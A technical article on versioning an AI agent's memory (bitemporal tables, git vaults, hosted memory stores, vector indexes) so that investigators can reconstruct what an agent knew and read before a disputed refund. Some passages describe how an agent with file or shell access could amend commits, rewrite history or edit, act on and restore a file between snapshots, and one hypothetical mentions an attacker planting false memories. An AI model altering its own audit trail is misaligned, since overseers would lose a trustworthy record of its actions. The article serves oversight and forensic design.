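The table also assumes that whoever corrected the memory supplied the date of the change. Suppose that on 12 June the agent learned only that Aster "is on the Standard plan", and the store used that day as the start of the new plan. A query on 20 July would then wrongly show Aster on Enterprise on 10 June, and the refund would look justified. Record time doesn't have this weakness, because the database's clock can supply it without anyone interpreting a sentence. An investigator can also get valid times from elsewhere, such as the billing system, but no other system records when the agent's store held a fact. A developer who can keep only one of the two should keep record time.

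### Systems that support as-of queries

Ordinary databases have offered record time for years. The SQL:2011 standard defines system-versioned tables, in which the database itself saves the old row whenever someone updates or deletes it. According to MariaDB's *Temporal Data Tables*, a developer can turn this on for an existing table with one command, and an investigator can then write:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customer_memory
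FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00';
```

A MariaDB setting makes every query in a session read the data as it stood at a chosen time, so an investigator can explore the old store without specifying the time in each one. MariaDB also lets a developer add valid time to the same table. A University of Arizona list of databases with similar features includes Microsoft SQL Server, SAP HANA and MarkLogic.

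Because the database records each change itself, it also captures an administrator's manual update, which an agent's own log would miss. The standard columns hold only times, so the author, session, source and prompt need their own columns or a separate log.

MariaDB's documentation mentions two problems that could mislead an investigator. The first arises because a database groups changes into transactions, and other users see none of a transaction's changes until it is complete. If a billing job wrote "Standard" at 14:00 on 10 June but did not complete its transaction until 15:00, a query by timestamp for 14:32 would return "Standard", although the agent could still see only "Enterprise" at that time. MariaDB can avoid this by recording transaction numbers instead of timestamps, and the documentation notes that the distinction may be crucial in forensic work. The second problem is that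 the standard backup program, mysqldump, did not copy historical rows in the versions the documentation covers. A company that restored such a backup after a disk failure would recover the current memories but not their history.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service of the same name that applies two timelines to a knowledge graph. Each extracted fact is stored as an edge between two entities and carries four timestamps: valid, invalid, created and expired. When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related edges. If the new fact contradicts an existing edge over the same period, Zep keeps the old edge and sets its invalid time to the moment the new fact became valid. Zep also links facts in both directions to their source episodes, which hold the original messages.

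With this design, the query above can miss facts that were in the store at the time, because Zep writes the end date onto the existing edge instead of creating separate rows like A and B. After the correction, the "Enterprise" edge has an invalid time of 1 June and an expired time of 12 June. A query for facts that were valid on 10 June and in the store at 14:32 that day then returns nothing, because the only edge present at that moment now has an end date of 1 June, which Zep added on 12 June. Investigators should filter by the created and expired times alone, and use the source episodes to work out which end dates the store already had.

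Zep's valid times also depend on how a model interprets the text. The extraction prompt instructs the model to use the message's date for facts in the present tense, so "Aster is on the Standard plan", written on 12 June, would get 12 June as its start, which is the error described earlier. Zep also gives the agent entity summaries alongside the facts and generates a new summary when new information about an entity arrives, but the paper describes timestamps only for edges. An as-of query could therefore recover every fact about Aster and still miss a summary that the agent read.

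If the model fails to extract a fact, the graph has no edge for it. When Qin and Lu ran Zep's graph engine, Graphiti, on a stream of 455 statements, it produced 110 edges with a small model and 367 with a larger one. The episodes still contain whatever the extraction missed, which is a good reason to keep them for as long as the graph.

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, July 2026) describes a cleaner way to handle updates. Each memory has a permanent identity node that holds no content. The text, embedding and four timestamps are in separate version nodes attached to it. An update closes the record period of the current version and adds a new one, so the old version keeps the valid dates it had at the time. Aster's plan would be stored as one identity node with two versions, and the query for 14:32 on 10 June would return "Enterprise".

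The agent gets a narrower tool that searches past memories by valid time only. Because the design leaves the old version's valid period open after an update, a search for Aster's plan on 10 June could return both "Enterprise" and "Standard". Investigators should use the underlying query, which also accepts a record time.

Niksarli and Baheti evaluated the store on 60 questions, ten of each of six types, from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long simulated conversations. They counted a search as successful if the answer appeared among the ten memories it returned. The ordinary search over current versions succeeded on 46.7% of all questions, including 90% of those about users' statements and 80% of those about facts that had changed. It succeeded on only 20% of questions about the assistant's statements, mainly because the system stores only users' messages.

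The time-aware search ran on two types of question. On changed facts it also scored 80%, but the updated values were still valid at the time of the question, so the test never required a value that had been replaced. It succeeded on 3 of 8 questions about dates, compared with 5 for the ordinary search. Niksarli and Baheti attribute the drop to fetching 100 candidates from all versions and applying the time filter afterwards. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing candidates doesn't lower the rank of those that remain. The right memory must have fallen outside the 100, failed the filter or ranked below old versions that passed it.

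None of the 60 questions was about what the store had held at an earlier record time. An investigator who knows the memory's identifier or subject can find this with an exact database lookup, which doesn't depend on similarity. Repeating the agent's search is harder because the order of the results matters. *Time and Space* (2026) also notes that both this store and Zep are built mainly for conversations and take dialogue turns as input. Someone who wants the same history for permissions or tool results would have to add it.

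The four timestamps go by different names in different systems, and confusing the pairs leads to wrong answers:

| System | Start and end in the world | Start and end in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | valid, invalid | created, expired |
| Niksarli and Baheti's store | valid_from, valid_to | tx_from, tx_to |
| TOKI | valid_from, valid_to | system_time_start, system_time_end |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | valid_from, valid_to | recorded_at, superseded_at |

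### Keeping old facts out of ordinary retrieval

Obsolete memories do their harm when the agent retrieves them, as the previous section explained. In a bitemporal store, a filter on current rows keeps most of them out of its searches. In the refund table, the filter is:

```sql
WHERE recorded_to IS NULL
  AND valid_from <= CURRENT_TIMESTAMP
  AND (valid_to IS NULL OR valid_to > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP)
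```

On 20 July this returns only row C. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* calls this default "now as-of now" and reserves the historical rows for audits, evaluations and debugging. A plain query on a system-versioned table already returns only current rows, so it needs no filter on record time. TOKI gets the same effect by marking every row "current" or "audit" and skipping the audit rows in normal retrieval.

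A vector search has to apply the filter before it picks the top results. Suppose Aster's plan has changed six times and the search returns five memories. The old versions resemble the question as closely as the current one does, so they could take all five places, and a filter applied afterwards would remove them all. Niksarli and Baheti avoid this with two indexes. They label the latest version of each memory "current", and ordinary searches use an index that contains only labeled versions. Historical searches use an index that contains every version.

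Keeping history this way need not reduce accuracy. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Liuyin Wang, 2026) presents Engram, a memory system that marks contradicted facts as invalid instead of deleting them and filters by time when it retrieves. On all 500 LongMemEval questions, the same model answered 83.6% correctly from what Engram retrieved and 73.2% from the full conversation history, which was about eight times as long. But the test was run only once, and it didn't compare Engram with and without its timestamps, so the gain may come from other parts of the retrieval.

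Zep instead gives the model each fact with its date range, and the model has to work out which fact applies. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when retrieving memories. In Qin and Lu's tests, Graphiti's results often contained both the current and the superseded value, and the small model reading them did not always choose correctly. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes APEX-MEM as also resolving changes at query time, while a system called MemStrata resolves them by applying fixed rules to a bitemporal record.

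Qin and Lu argue that a memory system should decide which value is current when new information arrives, and keep the value it replaces. Their system, P-Mem, links each value to the one it replaced and distinguishes values that have gone out of date from those that were always wrong. Their test used 140 cases in which a mistaken update changed an object's correct location and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the correct location in every case, but in none when retention was turned off. Graphiti kept the original location in every case but never restored it, because it has no operation that reopens an invalidated fact. Its record would still have been enough for an investigator, who could have read the old value there.

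P-Mem restores an old value by reopening its period, which creates a small problem for as-of queries. The periods alone then show the original location as current throughout, even while the mistaken one was in force. To get the sequence right, an investigator would also have to use the system's timestamped records of each operation. Qin and Lu tested only updates that arrived in the order they happened and left backdated reports to future work, so their tests don't cover cases like the correction to Aster's plan, which was backdated by eleven days.

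In tests on chat histories, P-Mem's filter for old values reduced outdated answers but lowered overall accuracy. On 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, P-Mem gave an outdated answer 10.9% of the time with the filter and 23.6% without it, compared with 19.4% for a rival system, MemoryOS. The filter compared dated messages at the time of the question, so this result supports hiding old values but doesn't test the stored history. Across all 500 questions, the filter lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. Accuracy fell most on questions that require adding things up, such as how many films a user has watched, because the filter treated separate events as updates of one fact. A store should therefore apply the filter to facts that have one current value, like a plan, but not to records of events.

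Like TEPA's archive, the filter fails when the system doesn't recognize that two memories concern the same fact. If "Aster's plan" and "Aster's subscription tier" are stored as separate memories, correcting one leaves the other marked as current. In P-Mem's largest test, 13% of the facts that had changed still had an outdated duplicate marked as current. These duplicates cause less trouble for an investigation than for the agent. An as-of query correctly returns them, because the agent could have retrieved them.

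### Recording what the agent read

Even a complete history of writes doesn't record which memories the agent read. If the refund agent had 4,000 memories on 10 June, an as-of query for that date returns all 4,000 but doesn't show whether the one about Aster's plan reached the model.

An execution trace, which lists an agent's tool calls, may identify a memory but not what it contained at the time, according to tianpan.co. The write history has that content, so an investigator needs a way to link the trace to the write history.

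The simplest connection is a read record, written whenever the agent retrieves memories and linked to whatever action follows. For the refund, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund of $4,800 to Aster, 10 June, 14:32:10 |
| Time of the memory search | 14:31:52 |
| Memory version in force | Change log position 10,803 |
| Search text | "Aster plan refund limit" |
| Returned, in order | mem-17 version 1; mem-42 version 1 |
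| Placed in the model's input | Both |

With snapshots after every 100 writes, the investigator loads the snapshot at position 10,800 and replays three changes to reconstruct the whole store. The investigator can also look up "Aster is on the Enterprise plan" directly by its identifier, mem-17 version 1.

The record should give the log position when the agent searched its memory, not when it acted. An agent that loads its memory at the start of a session may act on it an hour later. If someone corrected Aster's plan during that hour, an as-of query for the moment of the refund would return "Standard", although the agent was still working from "Enterprise". In the refund case, the correction came two days later, so the distinction makes no difference, but it matters in long sessions. A log position is also safer than a clock time, because two servers' clocks can disagree and several changes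 can occur in the same second.

Searches that return nothing are also worth recording. In one alternative history of the refund case, the plan had expired from memory before the agent paid, and an empty result at 14:31:52 would show this directly. The difference between the last two rows matters when the program retrieves more memories than it has room for and drops some before calling the model.

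Read records are small. An agent that searched its memory 5,000 times a day and logged 1 kB per search would add 5 MB a day, a tenth of the change log in the earlier example. Designs still often omit them. Qin and Lu's data model includes "usage edges" that link each version of a memory to the tasks that read it, which is what an investigator needs, but they didn't turn these edges on in any of their experiments. An investigator can't tell from a read record which memories the agent relied on, but can use it to narrow the candidates from 4,000 to two.

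### A shared marker for memory, prompts, model and index

An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its tools, the language model and the index it searches. Each of these usually has its own history, if it has one at all. tianpan.co's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* describes what can go wrong when a team restores the memory without the rest. In its hypothetical example, an attacker plants false memories on Tuesday, and on Thursday the team restores the memory store from Monday's backup. The vector index has a different backup schedule and still returns the planted text. Some restored memories use the old name of a tool that the team renamed on Wednesday. The system prompt still contains a correction added on Wednesday for behavior that the false memories had caused.

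Every restore in that example succeeds, but the resulting combination never existed before. This is a problem for a team that wants its agent back, and a worse one for an investigator, because the restored agent will run and behave plausibly even though its behavior is not evidence about the original agent.

The remedy is a shared marker, an identifier that stands for one combination of versions. In the refund case, the marker in force on 10 June might list:

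- the version of the system prompt and instruction files
- the version of the tool definitions and permissions, including the $5,000 and $500 limits
- the exact model version and its settings
- the embedding model and the configuration of the index

The company issues a new marker whenever any of these changes, and it writes the current marker into every change record and every read record. Memory changes too often to be on the list, so the company writes its log position into the same records. The marker and the log position together identify everything the investigator has to restore.

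The embedding model belongs on the list because embeddings from different models aren't comparable, even when they have the same length. A search that compares a new model's embedding of a question with an old model's embeddings of the memories returns poor results without an error message.

The index also needs its own log position, and the read record should contain both this and the store's position. Many systems update their index in the background, seconds or minutes after the memory changes. If the index at 14:31:52 had only processed changes up to position 10,790, the agent's search could not have found a memory written at 10,795, although an as-of query on the store would show it.

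A team that prefers snapshots can get the same result by taking them all at the same moment. When a database is spread over several disks, copies made three seconds apart can contradict each other, so storage engineers use consistency groups. The storage system briefly holds back all writes, copies every disk at the same instant and treats the copies as a single unit. An agent's memory and index can form such a group if the company controls both. The group can't include a model hosted by another company, so the marker can only record which version was in use, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time an investigator wants to run it.

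## Versioning memory files and hosted memory services

A developer who keeps an agent's memory in an SQL database can turn on record time with one command. A directory of text files has no equivalent command, so someone has to set up a separate way to record its history. Hosted memory services may include a history, but the provider decides what it contains and how long it is kept.

### Keeping memory files in git

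Git, the version-control program that most programmers use for source code, works equally well on a directory of notes. Each commit saves a snapshot of all the files in the directory, along with an author, a time, a message and a link to the previous commit. The chain of commits therefore serves as a change log.

The program around the agent should make the commits, because a model that has to remember to do it will sometimes forget. It should also keep the repository, where git stores the history, outside the memory directory. Otherwise the agent could alter the history with the same tools it uses to edit its notes. The following script does both:

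```bash
# The program around the agent runs this, under an account the agent can't use
export GIT_DIR=/srv/history/support-agent.git
export GIT_WORK_TREE=/srv/agent/memories

save() {
  git add --all --force
  git commit --quiet --allow-empty -m "$1"
  git push --quiet vault main
}

save "start session=s-0612-7"            # before the model starts
save "write session=s-0612-7 call=3"     # after each memory write
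save "end session=s-0612-7"              # when the session closes
```

The commit at the start of a session records any changes made since the last session ended, such as a manager's correction in a text editor, and keeps them separate from the agent's own changes. With `--allow-empty`, git makes this commit even if nothing changed, so every session has a commit hash that identifies the memory it started with. A read record can use that hash as its log position. The `--force` option makes git add files that a `.gitignore` file would otherwise exclude, which matters because an agent that can write to the directory could create a `.gitignore`.

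The last line of the function copies each commit to a second repository, here called "vault", on a server that the agent can't log in to. Anyone with permission to push there could still replace its history with a forced push. Git's documentation describes two server settings that prevent this:

```bash
git config --system receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git config --system receive.denyDeletes true
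```

The first blocks forced pushes, and the second blocks the usual workaround of deleting the branch and pushing a new version. Anyone who can edit files on the server can still remove a branch by hand, so the people who run the agent shouldn't also run the vault.

With this in place, an investigator can print the file as it stood on 10 June at 14:32:

```bash
git show 'main@{2026-06-10 14:32:00 +0000}:customers.txt'
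```

In the refund case, the output includes "Aster is on the Enterprise plan". The `+0000` sets the time zone to UTC. Without it, git uses the time zone of the investigator's computer and may return the file from several hours earlier or later. The investigator can recover the whole directory by giving the same expression, without the file name, to `git archive`, which does not change the live files.

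This command can return the wrong state when run in a copy of the repository. Git's manual explains that it looks up where the branch pointed at that time in the local repository. Git keeps that information in a reflog, a local list of when each branch moved, and a copy of the repository starts a new one. If the investigator copies the repository on 20 July and runs the command there, the new reflog begins on 20 July, so git prints a warning and returns the oldest state in the reflog, in which Aster is on the Standard plan. An investigator who overlooks the warning repeats the original mistake, now relying on output that looks like historical evidence.

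The command should therefore run in the original repository or the vault. Repositories on a server usually keep no reflog unless someone turns it on with `core.logAllRefUpdates`. Git also removes reflog entries after 90 days by default, so an investigation that began after 8 September might find none for 10 June. Setting `gc.reflogExpire` to "never" prevents this for commits that are still part of the branch. The alternative is to search by the date on each commit, which does survive copying:

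```bash
git rev-list -1 --before='2026-06-10 14:32:00 +0000' main
```

This prints the hash of the latest commit before the refund, and `git show` can then display any file from it.

### What git misses

Like any series of snapshots, a git history misses a change that the agent makes and reverses between two commits. Committing after every memory write leaves little opportunity for this, but an agent with access to a command line can edit a file, act on the edited version and restore the original within a single command.

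If two simultaneous sessions share one directory, a commit for the first may include an edit by the second and record it under the wrong session identifier. Giving each session its own working copy, which git calls a worktree, keeps their edits separate until the edits are merged.

Anyone with write access to a repository can rewrite its history. `git commit --amend` replaces the latest commit, and `git rebase` can replace any number of them. Each commit's hash depends on its contents and on the hash of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes every hash after it. An investigator can detect a rewrite by comparing the repository with the vault, or with a hash saved in a read record. Without either, the rewritten history looks normal. The local reflog may still list the replaced commits, but Git has commands to delete single entries or the whole log.

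The times and names on commits aren't reliable evidence either. Git's *Environment Variables* lists settings that override a commit's default author and date. According to *Changing the Timestamp of a Previous Git Commit*, searches by date use the committer date, which a user can set. Suppose the person who corrected Aster's plan on 12 June dated the commit 1 June, perhaps innocently, because the plan had changed on that date. The `rev-list` search for 10 June would then return "Standard", and the agent would appear to have ignored the correct plan. The vault's reflog would show that the commit arrived on 12 June, because the server records those times from its own clock.

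### File-system snapshots

Some file systems, including ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of an entire volume at one instant. The snapshot shares unchanged data with the live files, so at first it takes up almost no space. The agent doesn't have to do anything, and the snapshot includes uncommitted edits. If the vector index is on the same volume as the memory files, the snapshot captures both at the same moment. Snapshots are also more reliable than git for database files, because git might copy a file halfway through a write.

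However, a file-system snapshot records no author or reason, and it misses whatever happens between snapshots. If snapshots were taken every 15 minutes, the last one before the refund would be from 14:30. Administrators often keep frequent snapshots for only a day or two and then thin them out, so by 20 July only a daily or weekly copy might remain. Git is the better main record for text files, but snapshots are useful as an independent check on it and for files that Git handles badly.

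### Letta's git-backed memory

Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, has a system called *MemFS* that keeps each agent's memory in a git repository of text files. The agent works on a copy of the repository with ordinary file tools, and every memory edit becomes a commit. If an agent has a cloud backup, its commits also go to a repository that Letta hosts. Users are responsible for backing up agents that exist only on one computer.

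This design helps investigators work out what reached the model. Files at the top level of the directory go into the system prompt on every turn, while those in folders with their own index stay out until the agent needs them. The history of a top-level file therefore shows both what the store held and what the agent received, provided the agent's copy was up to date. Investigators should also check file locations, not just contents. If someone moved customers.txt into a folder with its own index on 9 June, its text would be unchanged, but the agent would no longer have seen Aster's plan automatically on 10 June.

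Letta also runs background agents that reorganize memory. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes one that reviews recent conversations in its own worktree and merges the results into the main memory. Another makes a backup, then splits and merges files until there are 15 to 25. These processes make searches by commit date less reliable. A background agent might commit a new memory at 14:20 and merge it at 15:00, so a search for 14:32 could return a memory the main agent didn't have yet. The reflog avoids this error because it records when the main branch moved. A model may also write the commit messages, so investigators should read the changes themselves rather than rely on the messages.

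Letta requires the agent to commit its edits before they take effect. An agent that can commit can usually also amend its commits, so a company that may need the commit history for an investigation should regularly copy it to a protected vault.

### Memorix

Restoring the right files still doesn't show which of them the program gave to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this delivery matters, using nine coding tasks that each required the agent to follow a particular rule. When the rules were in a file called CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed three of them in all four runs. After the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignores, the agent never followed those three. A git history would show the same text in both cases.

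Zhang and colleagues' research system, Memorix, gives an identifier to the exact set of files it delivers. It stores each file under a hash of its content. Editing a file adds a new version and keeps the old one, and deleting a file only marks it as deleted. Each folder is a list of hashes, so changing one file creates new lists only for the folders above it. Git works in much the same way up to this point.

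Memorix adds a record of the selection. A "Derivation" fixes a group of files at exact versions, and an "Environment" combines one or more Derivations into the directory that the agent reads. The Environment's identifier is a hash of its parts, so changing the version of any file changes the identifier. Each run can record the identifier it received. In the refund case, one identifier from 10 June would be enough to recover every memory file that Memorix had made available to the agent. A user rolls memory back by moving a pointer in the project to an earlier Environment.

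The identifier doesn't show which of those files the agent opened. If someone moves the pointer during a session, later reads come from a different Environment, so a single record from the start of the session would be incomplete. Memorix also delivers files through symbolic links, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a link can lead outside the store.

The Memorix evaluation measures whether agents do better work, and none of its five questions concerns reconstructing a past run. Agents with Memorix solved 64.6% of project-level coding tasks, compared with 59.6% for the best rival memory system and 44.4% without memory. The design assumes that a project largely determines in advance what an agent should read. That assumption is reasonable for software development but less so for a support agent, which needs a different customer's record in every conversation.

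### Anthropic's memory stores

With Anthropic's memory tool, described in the first section, the developer's application stores the memory files. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the agent's sessions and can also store its memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store in this service as a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a directory. Every change, whether made with the agent's file tools or by a direct request to the service, automatically creates an immutable version, so the agent doesn't have to save one itself.

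Anthropic's *Memory Versions* distinguishes four kinds of author. In the refund case, they could correspond to four different explanations of the correction on 12 June:

| Recorded author | What the record identifies | Possible correction on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The agent's session | The agent learned the new plan and updated its memory |
| User | A person, for example in Anthropic's web console | A manager edited the memory by hand |
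| API key | The key that a program used | A developer's script copied the plan from billing |
| Service account | An automated workload with its own identity | A scheduled job synchronized all the plans |

The record can therefore show whether the agent found the correct plan itself or a manager supplied it. But it doesn't always identify the person responsible. If the manager told the agent to make the correction, the version identifies only the session, and the investigator has to read the session's transcript to find the manager. If several people share an API key, it narrows the author down only to that group.

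Each version also contains the memory's path, its full text, the time, the type of change (created, modified or deleted) and a hash of the text. The current version's hash helps to prevent lost updates. For example, a script and a developer might both open Aster's file while it reads "Enterprise". The script changes the plan to "Standard". The developer, still working from the old copy, adds a note about invoices and saves the whole file, which puts "Enterprise" back. To avoid this, the developer can send their update with the hash of the text they originally read. The service then rejects the update if the stored text has changed, and the developer has to read the file again. Without this optional check, the old plan would return to the live memory, but the history would still contain both writes.

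No single call restores a memory or a whole store. To undo a change, a developer retrieves the old version and writes its text back, which creates another version. An investigator should write the old texts into a new store instead, so that the live agent doesn't start using them.

#### How long versions last

Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after its creation. It keeps recent versions of a live memory for longer, but doesn't specify how many count as recent. The 30-day period was the same in an earlier edition of Anthropic's guide, and the maximum store size has since risen from 2,000 memories to 10,000.

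The 30 days run from when a version was created, not from when another replaced it, which can make outdated memories harder to investigate. The "Enterprise" version dates from 20 May, so its guaranteed retention ended on 19 June, a week after the correction. A memory written in January and corrected in June would already be past its 30 days when it was corrected. The exception for recent versions applies only while the memory is live. In the refund case, consolidation on 15 June replaced Aster's separate memory with a merged one. If consolidation deleted the original, the exception no longer applied, and the service could have removed every version of the original by 20 July.

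Anthropic advises developers to export versions they need to keep longer than the service does. A daily job can request all versions created since its last run and save them somewhere the agent can't write. The service returns at most 20 versions per page when it includes their text, so exporting a day with 500 writes takes 25 requests.

#### Rebuilding the whole store at a past moment

Anthropic's *List memory versions* describes a request that returns the versions in a store, newest first, up to a chosen time. For each memory, the first version in that list is the one that was in force at the time. In Python, the procedure is:

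```python
T = "2026-06-10T14:32:00Z"
seen, files, gaps = set(), {}, []

versions = client.beta.memory_stores.memory_versions.list(
    store_id,
    extra_query={"created_at[lte]": T, "view": "full"},
)

for v in versions:                    # newest first
    if v.memory_id in seen:
        continue                      # an older version of the same memory
    seen.add(v.memory_id)
    if v.operation == "deleted":
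        continue                      # the memory no longer existed at T
    if v.redacted_at:
        gaps.append(v.memory_id)      # someone has removed the text
    else:
        files[v.path] = v.content
```

If all the versions still exist, `files` contains the complete store as of 14:32 on 10 June, including Aster's Enterprise plan. The program uses the path from each version because a memory may have been renamed since.

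If the service has removed the version from 20 May, the program finds nothing for Aster and gives no warning, so the investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent paid without a stored plan. To check for this, the investigator should also list the versions created after T. A memory's history always begins with "created", so if a memory is missing from the rebuilt store and its earliest surviving version is "modified" or "deleted", it must have had an earlier version. The earlier text may be unrecoverable, but the investigator will know that the rebuilt store could be incomplete.

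A session can use up to eight stores, and the investigator has to rebuild each one. Each store's name and description go into the agent's system prompt, but memory versions don't record changes to them because they belong to the store and not to any memory in it. If the developer runs the session on their own machines, a program there downloads a copy of each store for the agent and keeps it in sync. A change in the store might take a moment to reach the agent's copy, so a rebuilt store can be slightly ahead of what the agent could read.

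The session transcript can fill some of these gaps. It records the agent's reads and writes as tool calls with their results, so the transcript from 10 June should show the text the agent received when it opened Aster's file. Transcripts remain until the developer deletes them, so they can outlast the memory versions. A team with limited time should secure the transcripts and export the versions before rebuilding the store.

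#### Dreams

Anthropic also offers a form of consolidation called "dreams", which is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. It copies the store, then merges duplicates in the copy, replaces outdated entries with the latest values and adds new insights. The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two versions and discard the new one.

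This is much safer for an investigator than consolidation in place. If the merge on 15 June had been a dream, the original store would still have had a separate memory for Aster's plan. The record of the dream lists its inputs, model and instructions, and the transcript of the session that ran it remains available. An investigator could use the record and transcript to find out how the invoice note and the plan ended up in one sentence.

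However, the earlier state lasts only as long as the original store. Anthropic suggests that developers switch their agents to the new store and then archive or delete the original. Archiving suits an investigation because it makes the store read-only and can't be undone. Anthropic's *Memory Stores* warns that deleting the store makes all its memories and versions unretrievable. A developer who deleted the original on the morning of 15 June would have destroyed the "Enterprise" version five days after the refund, well within its 30 days. Since every dream produces another store and each organization has a limit on stores, teams that often run dreams have a reason to delete the old ones.

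Investigators also have to find the store the agent was using at the time. A store created on 15 June has no versions from 10 June, so an investigator who searches only that store could conclude that the agent had no memory on 10 June. A dream that produces a new store can take hours, and sessions may keep writing to the original while it runs. A correction written after the original was copied would probably be missing from the new store, so an investigator who finds outdated information there should check whether the original has the correction.

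### Google's Memory Bank

Google's Memory Bank, which stores short facts about users, keeps a revision each time a fact changes. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a feature that the other systems in this section lack. When a language model has updated a memory from a conversation, the revision contains both the fact it extracted and the result of merging it with the existing memory. For the merge with Aster's invoice preference, a revision might read:

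| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Extracted fact | Aster wants invoices by email |
| Memory after consolidation | Aster is on the Standard plan and wants invoices by email |

The investigator can see that this conversation supplied only the invoice preference and that the plan was already in memory. The pair also helps locate errors. Suppose Aster asked about the price of the Enterprise plan, and the memory now lists Aster as an Enterprise customer. If the extracted fact reads "Aster asked about Enterprise prices", the merge introduced the mistake. If it already lists Aster as a customer, the mistake came earlier. Either way, the investigator has to check the extracted fact against the conversation.

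Google's example revisions have no field for an author. Developers can partly make up for this by attaching labels, which are names and values they choose, when they generate memories. A label such as `session: s-0612-7` links a revision to the conversation it came from and can be used to filter searches. Labels are only as accurate as the program that adds them, and if it adds none, the investigator can see a revision's time and text but not its author.

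Memory Bank has a rollback command that returns one memory to a chosen revision. When the service generates memories, its response includes a reference to the previous revision of each memory it updated or deleted, so a program can save these references in case it needs to undo the change.

Revisions last 365 days by default. Developers can change this period or turn revisions off, either for all requests or for a single one. A single request with revisions turned off leaves no entry, so the next revision may appear to follow directly from the one before that request. If the memory's update time is later than its newest revision, something changed the memory without leaving a revision. This check works only until another change creates a new revision.

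#### The 48-hour limit

After a person or the consolidation process deletes a memory, its revisions remain accessible for at most 48 hours, even if they would normally last a year.

In the refund case, suppose the agent learns on 12 June that Aster is on the Standard plan. If consolidation updates the existing memory, the "Enterprise" revision from 20 May lasts until 20 May 2027. If it deletes that memory and creates a new one, the revision may be gone by 10:05 on 14 June, five weeks before the investigation opens. The agent has the correct plan either way, so nobody would notice the loss until they needed the history.

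The safest approach is to save a memory's revisions as soon as consolidation deletes it, because a weekly export would be too late. The response to a generation request identifies the deleted memories, so the program that sent the request can immediately retrieve their revisions and copy them to separate storage.

The limit also makes it hard to rebuild the whole store, because the documented request lists revisions for only one memory at a time. For each current memory, an investigator can take the latest revision from before 14:32 on 10 June and skip any with an empty fact, which marks a deletion. Memories deleted since then no longer appear among the current ones, so the investigator would need their names from a saved list, and those names help only until the 48 hours have passed. A company that uses Memory Bank for consequential decisions should keep its own change log from the start.

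### Comparing the services

Amazon's AgentCore Memory groups sessions by the person or agent they belong to and deletes empty sessions after a day, according to AWS's *ListSessions*. Its list of sessions is therefore not a complete record of every session opened.

Teams that use memory from Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI or another provider can run a short trial to find out what history they could retrieve. They store "Aster is on the Enterprise plan", have the agent change it to "Standard", edit it by hand and delete it. Then they try to retrieve every earlier version, with the time and author of each change. Trying again after three days and after five weeks would reveal limits like Google's 48 hours and Anthropic's 30 days. If the service returns only the current text, the team has to send every write through its own program and log it there.

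The table compares the systems whose histories this section described in detail. The git column is for a setup with the script and protected vault from the beginning of the section.

| | Git with a vault | Letta MemFS | Anthropic memory stores | Google Cloud Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | Session identifier in the message; the author name can be false | Commit author and message, with the same weakness | Session, user, API key or service account | No author in the example revisions; developers can add labels |
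| Whole store at a past moment | One command | One command in the agent's repository | A short program that combines the versions | One memory at a time; deleted memories need a saved name |
| After a memory is deleted | Old text stays in the history | Old text stays in the history | Versions stay for at least 30 days from their creation, unless someone deletes the store | Revisions stay for at most 48 hours |
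| Normal lifetime of old text | Until someone rewrites or deletes the history | Until someone rewrites or deletes the history | 30 days, longer for recent versions of live memories | 365 days by default |
| Export | Copy the repository | Copy the repository | Request the versions, 20 per page with text | Request the revisions of each memory |

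## Versioning a vector database and repeating a past search

The histories described so far give an investigator the text of old memories. An agent with a vector database receives only the few memories that its search returns. If the company logged their identifiers, the investigator can look them up. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the search, which requires more than restoring the old text.

### How an overwrite changes the ranking

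A vector search returns the K memories whose embeddings score closest to the query's. A common score is cosine similarity. When every embedding has length 1, it equals the dot product:

sim(q, m) = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ

Embeddings of two numbers are enough to show the effect of an overwrite. If the query "What plan is Aster on?" has the embedding (1, 0), a memory's similarity to it is the first number in that memory's embedding.

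| Memory | Embedding before the overwrite | Similarity | Embedding after the overwrite | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster's plan | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Refund limits for each plan | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |

If the search returns one memory, the agent gets Aster's plan before the overwrite and the refund limits afterwards. Nobody touched the memory about refund limits. It now ranks first because the one above it moved. (Changing "Enterprise" to "Standard" would probably move a real embedding much less than this. Merging in an unrelated subject, as consolidation did on 15 June, could move it further.)

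Suppose the investigator finds the old sentence in the change log and writes it back into the database. If the database stores text and embedding as separate fields, this changes the text back to "Enterprise" but leaves the embedding at (0.6, 0.8). The search still returns the refund limits, and an investigator who trusts it will conclude that the agent never saw Aster's plan. Computing a new embedding from the old sentence solves this only if the investigator uses the embedding model the agent used on 10 June.

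### What has to stay the same

To repeat a search, an investigator needs all of the following as they were at the time:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Stored vectors | They determine the scores, and every memory in the store competes for a place |
| Embedding model and exact version | The query's embedding is comparable only with vectors from the same model |
| Query text | The agent often writes its own query, which may differ from the customer's words |
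| Filters | A filter on customer or date decides which memories can appear at all |
| Number of results | A search for five memories leaves out the one that ranks sixth |
| Reranker | This second model reorders the first results and may drop some |
| Index type and settings | They determine which memories the database compares with the query |

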